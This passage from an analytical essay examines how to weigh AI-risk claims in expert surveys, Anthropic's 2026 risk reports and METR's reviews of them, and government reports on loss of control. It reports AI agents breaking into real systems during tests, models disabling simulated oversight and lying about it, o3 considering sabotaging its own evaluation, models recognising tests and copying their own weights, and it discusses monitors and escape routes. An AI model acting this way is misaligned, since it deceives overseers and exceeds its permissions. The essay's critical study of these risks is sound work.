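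Saeri and colleagues' panel still looks somewhat more worried, even though the researchers asked about one type of risk at a time and set the death toll at a million rather than 50, which should have made their figures lower. Part of the difference is that they report means and the institute reports medians. A few very high estimates can pull a mean to three times the median, as in the AI Impacts survey. The choice of experts also matters, because some volunteered through a public form and each rated only the risks within their own field. Only 120 of the 272 experts named dangerous capabilities as an area of expertise, so the 21.5% can't be the opinion of the whole panel. People who spend their careers on a danger may understand it best, but they may also have chosen it because it frightened them, a bias that Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

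The 95% confidence interval around the 21.5% average is 17% to 26%. It shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, not the range in which the true risk probably lies. If all the experts were wrong in the same way, the interval could be very narrow and still far from the true risk.

The study's other headline result is that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. These risks overlap a great deal. An AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon could count under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities", and the same failure of regulation might make a dozen of the others more likely. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the risks as independent and calculate that the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, and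 they didn't ask the panel for the chance that at least one would happen.

Scribner's chart of these figures appeared in an article about how AI could kill everyone. The chart's label, "catastrophic harm", is accurate, but a reader who has just learned about rogue AI and biological weapons is unlikely to guess that an expensive enough wave of fraud might count.

### What the respondents' reasons add

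A survey percentage does badly on the mechanism test because it contains no causal path. Some surveys also collect written reasons, which can partly fix this. One of Saeri and colleagues' experts expected that by 2030 AI models would complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and so could sustain sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Others can check whether models are getting that good and whether the infrastructure has adequate defences. Another expert, commenting on AI that pursues its own goals, wrote that no existing tool was advanced enough to create its own goals. The average for that risk combines estimates from people who think the danger is close and people who doubt that the idea makes sense.

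Reading the experts' reasons can also show that an estimate is less well supported than it appears. The panel gave environmental harm from AI a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030, even if companies and governments took sensible precautions. Ecological devastation across a continent, more than a million deaths or $100 billion of losses would each count as catastrophic. In support of the estimate, Saeri and colleagues quote a comment that data centres and large models will go on consuming energy and straining resources. That is a good reason to expect the harm to continue, but it doesn't explain how the harm would reach any of these levels within five years. Other experts may have had better arguments, though only 34 people on the panel claimed expertise in this risk.

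In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, optimists and pessimists both thought faster progress was more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's dispute with their critics over warning shots. If a serious AI accident leads to strict new rules, the optimists' reason will look more plausible, but if governments ignore it, their low estimates will lose some of their support.

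*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more thorough attempt to find out why people disagree. The organisers brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. The worried group, all experts on the subject, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They worked together to find the questions that divided them, but neither side changed its estimates much. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, and included large falls in population or in human wellbeing as well as extinction, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. The broader definition explains some of this agreement. Even so, many of the sceptics seem to think that AI could do something terrible, but probably not this century.

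## Reading an AI company's safety documents

Few of the people who answer such surveys have worked with the models that AI companies have not released. Anthropic disclosed one of these in August 2026, under the name Model 2, and had no plans to release it. Staff were already using it "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). For systems like this, a company's own safety documents are often the only public source. But the company, which has a product to sell, chooses what goes into them.

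### What each kind of document commits the company to

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules about which safeguards a model needs. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

A company can rewrite the commitments in its own safety framework. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, complains that the third version of Anthropic's policy drops its commitment to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about the risk, regardless of what its rivals do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

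Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads these documents closely, now takes them seriously but not literally. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz), he predicts that a company will move a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and will act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. That may be realistic, but it turns a rule into a statement of intent. A rule written in advance is meant to bind the company when breaking it looks most sensible.

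Anthropic also publishes a safety roadmap with dated goals, which are easier to check. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding holes in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It had "moderate confidence" that it would do this by January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met the goal in October, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

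A risk report states how dangerous the company thinks its models were on a given date, and commits the company to very little. A model report, often called a system card, describes the tests on one model around the time of its release. Essays by executives usually commit the company to nothing. One exception is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, in which Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whether or not other companies did the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reported that the evaluators had started work by November.

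### From catastrophe to a threshold

Nobody can directly test whether a model would cause a catastrophe. Instead, a company has to describe how one could happen, which is called a threat model, then work out which abilities the model would need and choose the level of ability that should count as a warning.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a threat model in which AI takes over AI research and better AI builds still better AI. In the most extreme version, this would produce an "effective scaleup" of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. The threshold is far lower, at twice the pace of progress before AI began to help, and Anthropic treats it as an early warning rather than the danger itself.

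Anthropic tests how close its models are to replacing its researchers by asking the models to diagnose research problems that its staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could fully replace its research staff.

Each step from the catastrophe to the test score can leave something out. Models can also become too capable for the tests. Anthropic admitted that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", which made it less confident than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic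 har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

It matters a lot whether a company delays a release whenever it can't rule out danger or only when it has proof of danger. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. If OpenAI had required proof that Astra was dangerous, the same doubt would have let the release go ahead.

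Anthropic is most explicit about loss of control in its discussion of automated research. It says that models that developed dangerous goals while doing most of the research could cause harm "up to and including humanity losing control over civilization entirely". It gives no probability for this because its staff "do not have consensus on a specific likelihood".

### Why Anthropic called the risk "low"

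The rating that received the most attention was for misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic worries that an AI with powerful access inside an organisation could use that access to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, escaping from the company's computers and undermining decisions in major governments.

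Anthropic defines misalignment as something going on inside the model that could influence its output, and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for the model. This definition excludes honest mistakes. Mowshowitz thinks it leaves out too much. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, and he argues that most of the harm was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

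Anthropic then breaks the risk into parts. For each kind of misalignment,

risk = P(it occurs) × harm if it occurs × share of that harm that nobody prevents.

It adds up the results for three kinds, and its judgements are all in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would anyone prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known: Anthropic has reason to think it exists | Expected harm is low | Likely |
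| Unknown, severe and pervasive, so that it affects a broad range of situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to particular situations | Expected harm is low, but with less confidence | Likely |

The "very unlikely" in the middle row comes from four weaker claims. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments in which it deliberately trained bad models, "somewhat unlikely" based on a review of the training process, and "unlikely" based on tests of the finished models. Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are reasonably independent, but these four aren't very independent because they all depend on Anthropic's ability to recognise severe misalignment when it happens.

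That is why the first claim in the argument carries so much weight. It holds that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight on purpose. Anthropic concedes that if this is wrong, many of its other claims fail too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some severe hidden misalignment. If Anthropic would notice it four times out of five, then finding nothing reduces the chance to about 2%. If the model could hide it nine times out of ten, finding nothing only reduces the chance to about 9%. (The numbers are invented, since Anthropic gives none.)

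Anthropic's recent history gives some reason to doubt that it would notice. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a fourth, which it discovered in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, that found nothing else as bad.

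Mowshowitz reasonably asks how sure Anthropic can be that it would notice something worse, since it looked for these incidents only after the trouble at OpenAI. The incidents show that for months Anthropic missed behaviour that was in its own records. That reflects badly on its safeguards, but it is much weaker evidence that the models are good at hiding what they do.

The incidents led Anthropic to raise its rating from "very low" to "low". It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had become less certain. Mowshowitz points out that "very low" contradicts one of Anthropic's own claims, which rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", because the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. He is inclined to call the overall risk "medium". He also doubts that the eight pathways can represent every danger, since Anthropic has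 planned its defences around them and the real problem might lie elsewhere.

Few statements about AI risk do better than this one on the mechanism test, because readers can find the claim they doubt and see what depends on it. It does worse on hedging. "Low" has no strict definition, so two people could agree on every claim and still choose different words for the conclusion.

### What METR thought of the argument

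Three METR researchers reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

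A model may pose little risk because its safeguards are strong or because it isn't capable enough to get around them, and only strong safeguards are reassuring once a more capable model arrives. If METR is right, Anthropic's rating depends mostly on the model's limited abilities. The rating could be accurate for July 2026 and out of date a few months later, even if none of the safeguards get worse.

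The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. The words "far from adequate" appeared in print, which is a good sign, because a company using its veto to protect its image would probably have removed them first.

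Redaction was a bigger problem in METR's separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other AI developers. This could well be true, since a good description of how to speed up AI research would be useful to a rival, but readers still have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

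Another advantage of reviewing several companies at once is that the companies can't each choose their own definitions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot of such a review, covering the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### How "low" fits with 10% to 25%

Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 10% to 25%, and his company, Anthropic, calls the risk "low". These statements don't contradict each other, because they are about different risks. Anthropic was rating its own models as they stood on 15 July 2026, and one way they might go wrong. Amodei's range has no deadline, so it presumably covers models that nobody has built yet. It may also cover other companies' models and people who use AI as a weapon.

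A small risk today can be part of a large risk over time. Suppose today's models carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and each generation is three times as risky as the one before. The fifth generation would carry a risk of 8.1%, and the chance that at least one of the five causes a catastrophe would be nearly 12%. Someone who believed this could honestly call the present risk low and still give an overall figure within Amodei's range.

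People inside Anthropic do seem to hold both views. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". A year later, Evan Hubinger, one of the report's two internal reviewers, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

This consistency is easy to achieve, though, because a word like "low" without a number is compatible with almost any forecast. Most people would be content for Anthropic to carry on if "low" meant one chance in ten thousand, but they would want the company to stop if it meant 3%.

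Amodei has since objected to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. In his November essay he argues that the risk depends on people's choices, and that the right choices could make it very small. He is right that the risk isn't fixed, but we can still estimate it by averaging over the choices people might make. If the chance of catastrophe is 2% with careful development and 40% with careless development, and the two are equally likely, the overall chance is 21%. Amodei's objection is a reason to ask for the separate estimates for careful and careless development as well as the overall one.

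### The official report and the essay

Anthropic's report and Amodei's September essay appeared a month apart, and both responded to incidents in which AI agents had attacked real computer systems. Anthropic changed its rating in the report from "very low" to "low", while Amodei used his essay to call for the whole industry to slow down.

One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

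That claim has four of the five parts and lacks only a probability. The outcome is that a swarm *could* do this, which is weaker than saying that one will. The condition is that AI gets more capable while staying about as misaligned, and the deadline falls between March and September 2027. Amodei wrote in his own name, but as a chief executive announcing company policy.

The essay is much more alarming than the report, but it is at least as careful in one respect. Amodei commits himself to a period and a scale of damage, whereas Anthropic's report gives neither for its misalignment rating. The report, however, ties its doubts to particular claims. It warns, for instance, that dangerous abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Amodei's main hedges, "could" and "it's my worry", show that he is unsure but not which step he is unsure about.

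Both documents might be right. METR explains the low rating by saying that the models couldn't yet do enough damage. That fits Amodei's fear, because he thinks the models are already misaligned and are becoming capable of such damage.

### Revisions that Anthropic announced, and one it made quietly

Anthropic announces many of its changes. Its August report opens with a list of changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, including new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz considers the research threshold fine but harder to parse. He is more worried about the weapons threshold because it depends only on whether AI can replace scarce human experts, not on other ways AI might help develop such weapons.

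Outside pressure led to another revision. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from automated research, and METR said in May that it expected the public version to change. Anthropic has also withdrawn a statement to Congress that the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

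In August, Anthropic revised its February risk rating for ordinary chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". It was quiet only in that Anthropic put it deep inside a 186-page document. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, which outsiders would probably never have learned of otherwise. Still, the company had rated the risk very low while one of its main defences had a gap it didn't know about, which is a reason to trust its current ratings a little less.

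### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Alexander describes three versions of the charge that AI companies warn of disaster for commercial reasons. The warnings might be hype, meant to suggest that software capable of killing everyone must also be capable of work such as accounting. They might distract people from harms such as plagiarism and water use. Or the companies might want regulation that shuts out all but a few large, well-connected firms.

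Alexander calls all three "clearly false" and says that as corporate plots they would be "incredibly dumb". He argues that independent researchers are as worried as company employees, and that several people have given up large sums to say so. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million. Alexander also shows that the executives' fears are older than their companies. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried in public about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate.

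The history is the strongest part of this reply because it shows that Amodei can't have invented the fear to sell Claude, and that his 2026 plan closely resembles what he hoped for in 2017. But the 2013 discussion also shows that he and Yudkowsky belonged to the same small circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the conclusion independently.

The reply works less well against a milder charge, that a company can sincerely believe in the danger and still favour the rules that suit it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and should not be the one to police the industry. Some evidence supports the milder charge. Anthropic sent Congress a draft bill that, on Calvin's reading, would override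 significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's AI. A company motivated only by fear of AI would be unlikely to want those provisions, though Calvin grants that the bill also had good ones.

Readers can judge a company's warning partly by what the company gives up to act on it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up. A firm that only wanted publicity could have found a way to get it while giving up less. Still, a pause on releases doesn't stop a company from using its best models itself. An analyst quoted by Axios suggested in August that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if its rivals slowed down and it did not pause internally.

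Reassuring statements can be just as self-interested. Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, and Jensen Huang sells AI chips. Anthropic's "low" risk rating allows it to keep building and selling its models. These interests don't make the statements wrong, just as Amodei's shares don't make him wrong.

If a company has a motive to call its risk low almost regardless of the facts, its doing so is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose it would call the risk low 95% of the time when it is low and 80% of the time when it isn't. The statement then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2. The admissions in Anthropic's report are more informative than the rating, because a company about to sell shares has little reason to invent an eleven-month gap in its defences.

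## Reading what government-commissioned reports say about loss of control

Governments don't sell AI models, so they have less reason than Anthropic to call the risk low, but they have their own interests. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), British and French ministers hoped that AI would grow their economies and warned that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". Ministers who want people to adopt AI have reason to look into its dangers but also to avoid frightening anyone.

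Readers can judge how much official weight a report carries by asking who commissioned it, who wrote it, who could veto the wording and whether the government has adopted the findings. Journalists often mention only who commissioned it, but a consultancy can reach its own conclusions under a government contract, and a government can publish a paper without accepting any of it.

### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

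In November 2023, countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. His team produced the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, two short updates that autumn, and a second edition in February 2026.

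For the second edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues explain that independent experts wrote the text and had full discretion over it. In the October 2025 update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, add that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the chair has ultimate responsibility. So no government has a formal veto. No government has to accept the findings either, because a disclaimer states that the report doesn't represent the views of the governments that supported it. (According to the same disclaimer it doesn't represent the chair's views, which must be an odd position for the person responsible for it.)

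The contributors disagree strongly with one another. Geoffrey Hinton is a senior adviser. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped write the first edition, later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the first edition before it came out.

Governments also choose which of a report's findings to pass on. The Australian government's web page about the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues summarises the risks in three bullet points. The report covers two kinds of malfunction, unreliability and loss of control. The web page's example of a malfunction is an AI system that gives misleading information, and it leaves out loss of control.

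### What counts as loss of control

In the first edition, Bengio defined loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the second, Bengio and colleagues wrote that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose people could stop a rogue system only by shutting down every data centre on a continent. The shutdown would be a clear path to regaining control, so the case arguably falls outside the old definition, but it would also be extremely costly, so the case meets the new one.

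*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) welcomes the new wording because it supposedly limits the term to catastrophic or existential dangers. This goes too far, because something can be impossible to get rid of and still be tolerable. Both the *Interim Report* and the first edition point out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without making the internet collapse. The 2026 edition's executive summary also keeps the old phrase, so its writers can't have attached much importance to the change.

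The EU's code of practice for AI companies defines loss of control much more broadly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes its definition, which requires only that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". OpenAI's agents arguably met that definition when they attacked Hugging Face, though nobody would call the result irreversible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition, even though Californian law and the EU code already require companies to address loss of control. Officials using different definitions can therefore truthfully disagree about whether it has ever happened.

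Both full editions also concentrate on *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people in charge. In the passive kind, people hand over decisions and gradually stop checking them. Bengio notes in the first edition that researchers have studied passive loss of control even less. His team's finding that current systems can't cause a loss of control covers only the active kind.

### What an AI system would need, and what it lacks

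Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control. They are a system's ability to act on its own over long periods, deceive people, infer what they believe, recognise its own situation, evade oversight, persuade people and make copies of itself. A system would have to combine several of these in the real world, and experts don't agree on which combination would be enough.

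The corresponding table in the 2025 edition had ten entries. The three no longer listed are developing better AI, hacking, and doing general research, though the text still discusses the first two. This matters to anyone who uses the table as a checklist, because Amodei's alarm in September 2026 was mainly about AI agents that hack and AI that helps build its successors.

The second edition's central finding is that current systems show early signs of these capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". Bengio and colleagues reach this conclusion because AI agents lost track of long tasks, often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles, and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers in the cloud, which an escaping system would probably have to do. In at least one laboratory study, a model did copy what researchers had told it were its own code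 and weights to a new server, but only after they had given it the opportunity.

This finding will go out of date, because the evidence behind it ends in December 2025. Bengio and colleagues reported in their October update that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. That is a doubling about every four and a half months, compared with an average of seven months since 2019. At the slower pace, a two-hour limit would rise to six or seven hours after another year, and at the faster pace to more than thirteen. AI's current failures on long tasks are therefore a poor reason to feel safe for long.

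The report gives no probability of loss of control. It calls the likelihood uncertain and the potential severity extreme, and it lists "uncertainty estimation" among the gaps in the evidence. Its writers were evidently willing to include numbers they trusted. The second edition includes forecasts of AI capabilities developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and the October update cites a prediction, made with 95–100% confidence by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that AI will make cyberattacks more effective by 2027.

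### How the wording changed between editions

| | *Interim Report*, May 2024 | Bengio, January 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from current systems | "Negligible" | Not "any meaningful risk" | "Early signs" of the capabilities, but not enough |
| Experts who think loss of control is likely | Mentioned | Mentioned | No separate mention |
| Experts who think it is less likely but still worth attention | "Low-likelihood" | "Modest-likelihood" | "Sufficiently likely that they merit attention" |
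| Main support for the concern | Mathematical models, a few case studies | The same, plus tests of new models | Laboratory experiments |

The first row changed because of evidence. In 2024 the case for concern relied on mathematical models in which most goals give a capable system a reason to avoid interference. Bengio explained in the first edition that some of the key models rest on the false assumption that an AI system is equally likely to pick up any of the goals that fit its training. The first edition also reported early tests in which OpenAI's o1 showed "rudimentary" versions of several relevant capabilities.

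Experiments then largely replaced the mathematics. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some of the models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In another test, researchers told OpenAI's o3 that the company might remove the model's knowledge if it scored high on questions about dangerous abilities. The model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility that the task was a test and included the question, "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?"

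The updates show how quickly this evidence built up. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a "small number" of studies had found models that could detect tests, and stressed that the evidence came mostly from laboratories. By February 2026, they wrote that models "now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests". The November update (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) covered safeguards, and Bengio concedes in the foreword that it is often uncertain how well current ones prevent harm.

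In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues don't reconcile their central finding with their warning that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The executive summary states without qualification that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". Experts know this mostly from testing those systems. If models can recognise tests and sometimes underperform on them, a poor result is weaker evidence that the capability is missing. It would have been consistent to express less confidence in the central finding too.

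The changes to the likelihood wording are harder to explain. "Low" in the interim report became "modest" in the first edition. Bengio's team reported some growth in the relevant capabilities over those months, but never gave this as the reason for the change. The second edition groups experts who think loss of control is likely with those who only think it deserves attention. This puts Yudkowsky, whose estimate is roughly 99%, in the same group as someone who says 1% but wants more research.

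The second edition also left out two useful passages. In 2025, Bengio had written that AI was unlikely to develop the capabilities needed for loss of control within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule it out. That is the closest any edition comes to a forecast on the subject. He had also admitted that researchers had described the routes from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". The 2026 section is better on how people might lose control, but it has very little on how that would kill anyone.

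### The British papers of 2023

The UK government published *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) and two other papers shortly before the Bletchley summit. Eight experts, including Bengio and Paul Christiano, commented on it, but the government decided the final text. Even so, the government presented it as a discussion paper and not as its policy.

According to extracts in the link post *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”*, many experts were concerned that a loss of control could be "permanent and catastrophic". This would require AI systems to have or gain some control over things like armies or financial systems. The paper calls this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". This combination of a severe outcome, a few conditions and disagreement among experts therefore predates the work of Bengio's team.

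One of the other two papers dealt with people using AI to do harm by 2025. It drew on intelligence assessments, according to the press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The other was *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), by the Government Office for Science. The office consulted over 50 experts and printed "NOT A STATEMENT OF GOVERNMENT POLICY" at the top of the pages, presumably to keep newspapers from describing the paper as policy.

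At the summit, officials and experts discussed loss of control at a roundtable. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) record their view that current systems were "relatively easily controlled" because they needed human prompting and generally failed at planning over time. Developers have since built agents that work for hours without prompting, and by 2026 Bengio's team had to give other reasons, such as failure on longer tasks. The conclusion has stayed the same, although one of the 2023 reasons for it has gone and the other has become much weaker. This isn't dishonest, since a system could improve a great deal and still be far from dangerous, but it is worth checking how many of the current reasons still hold.

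### Gladstone AI and the "extinction-level threat"

In March 2024 a very different document reached the newspapers. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reported that the US State Department had paid for it under a contract worth $250,000. The contractor was Gladstone AI, a four-person company that gives government employees briefings on AI. (One of its recommendations was that the government should invest heavily in educating officials about AI.)

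*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) describes loss of control as a future system becoming "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". It argues that competition pushes companies to build such systems too fast. According to TIME, Harris, Harris and Beall also wrote that advanced AI might be uncontrollable if companies developed it with current techniques, and that it "could behave adversarially to human beings by default". Headlines quoted their statement that AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species".

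The report's first page has a disclaimer that its views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State" or of the government, and a State Department official repeated this to CNN. The department commissioned the report to help it decide whether to add AI to the dangers it monitors, and didn't answer when TIME asked what it had decided. It is therefore wrong to introduce the report's claims with "the US government has found" instead of "a report for the US government argues."

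The evidence included conversations with over two hundred people, among them "formal and informal contacts" at the leading AI companies. Many of the companies' safety staff were apparently worried about the incentives behind their executives' decisions. As with Jacob Coxon's post, this is much better evidence about the companies than about what a future system would do. Harris and colleagues' summary doesn't give the number of interviewees who expected a disaster. Safety staff who agree to talk to a consultancy about catastrophic risk are also probably more worried than their colleagues.

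The works Harris and colleagues cite for catastrophic risk include a mathematical paper called *Optimal policies tend to seek power*. Bengio's team discussed this kind of result at length, then warned that it doesn't show what real systems are likely to do. The summary by Harris and colleagues doesn't include that warning.

Elsewhere, though, they call the "timescale and degree of risk" highly uncertain and admit that some of their recommendations may be flawed. One recommendation was to make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Greg Allen, a policy expert at a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt it. David Bader, a data scientist, said in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) that there was "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats".

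Gladstone and Bengio's team hardly differ on whether extinction is possible, and neither gives a probability. Bengio's team has mentioned in every full edition that some experts take "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity" seriously, but it recommends nothing. Gladstone's three authors make the claim themselves and call for drastic action. A worst case is very easy to assert. An asteroid could also pose an extinction-level threat in the worst case, and we would want to know how often such asteroids arrive before taking drastic action.

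### The Singapore Consensus

In May 2026 the government of Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 13 countries to agree on priorities for safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out in July. A government agency helped run the process, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba took part in their individual capacities. The text went through several rounds of comments and is meant to record "points of broad consensus".

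The report acknowledges that assessing the risk of losing control is "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", though researchers can now measure some of the components. It repeats that current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control. A page later, it reports "credible fears" that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

These statements don't contradict each other, because they concern different routes to loss of control. The fear of invasive species is about people deliberately releasing agents that can sustain themselves. The writers mention existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay their running costs, and suggest that a system as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could make such agents much harder to stop. Such an agent wouldn't have to outwit its developers, because they would have released it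 on purpose.

The reassuring statement in the Singapore text has weaker support than it appears to. It cites only the *International AI Safety Report*, and the link leads to the January 2025 edition, which was a year and a half old when the Singapore text appeared. A reader who finds the same conclusion in the report's February 2026 edition and in the Singapore text of July 2026 might think that two groups of experts had looked at the newest systems, when the Singapore text was citing an older edition of the same report.

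The two groups also overlap. Bengio sat on the Singapore steering committee, and Sören Mindermann was scientific lead of the first *International AI Safety Report* and a lead writer in Singapore. By Goldman's reasoning, their agreement adds little evidence. The passage about invasive species is more informative because the writers didn't take it from the earlier reports.

### The key sentences side by side

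The grades below are for each short statement together with the explanation around it.

| Source | Statement | Mechanism | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023 | "A hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" | Fair: AI would need control of something important, such as an army | Poor: it expresses doubt but not how much |
| Harris and colleagues, 2024 | AI "could behave adversarially to human beings by default" | Fair: it blames current techniques and competition, but relies on disputed theory | Poor: "could" and "by default" pull in opposite directions |
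| Bengio, 2025 | Without extremely rapid progress, the capabilities are "unlikely" within several years | Good: it names the capabilities and what their arrival depends on | Good: it has a condition and a rough deadline, though no number |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | "Early signs of relevant capabilities", but not enough | Good: others can test each capability | Fair: it is precise about the gaps but too sure of the tests |
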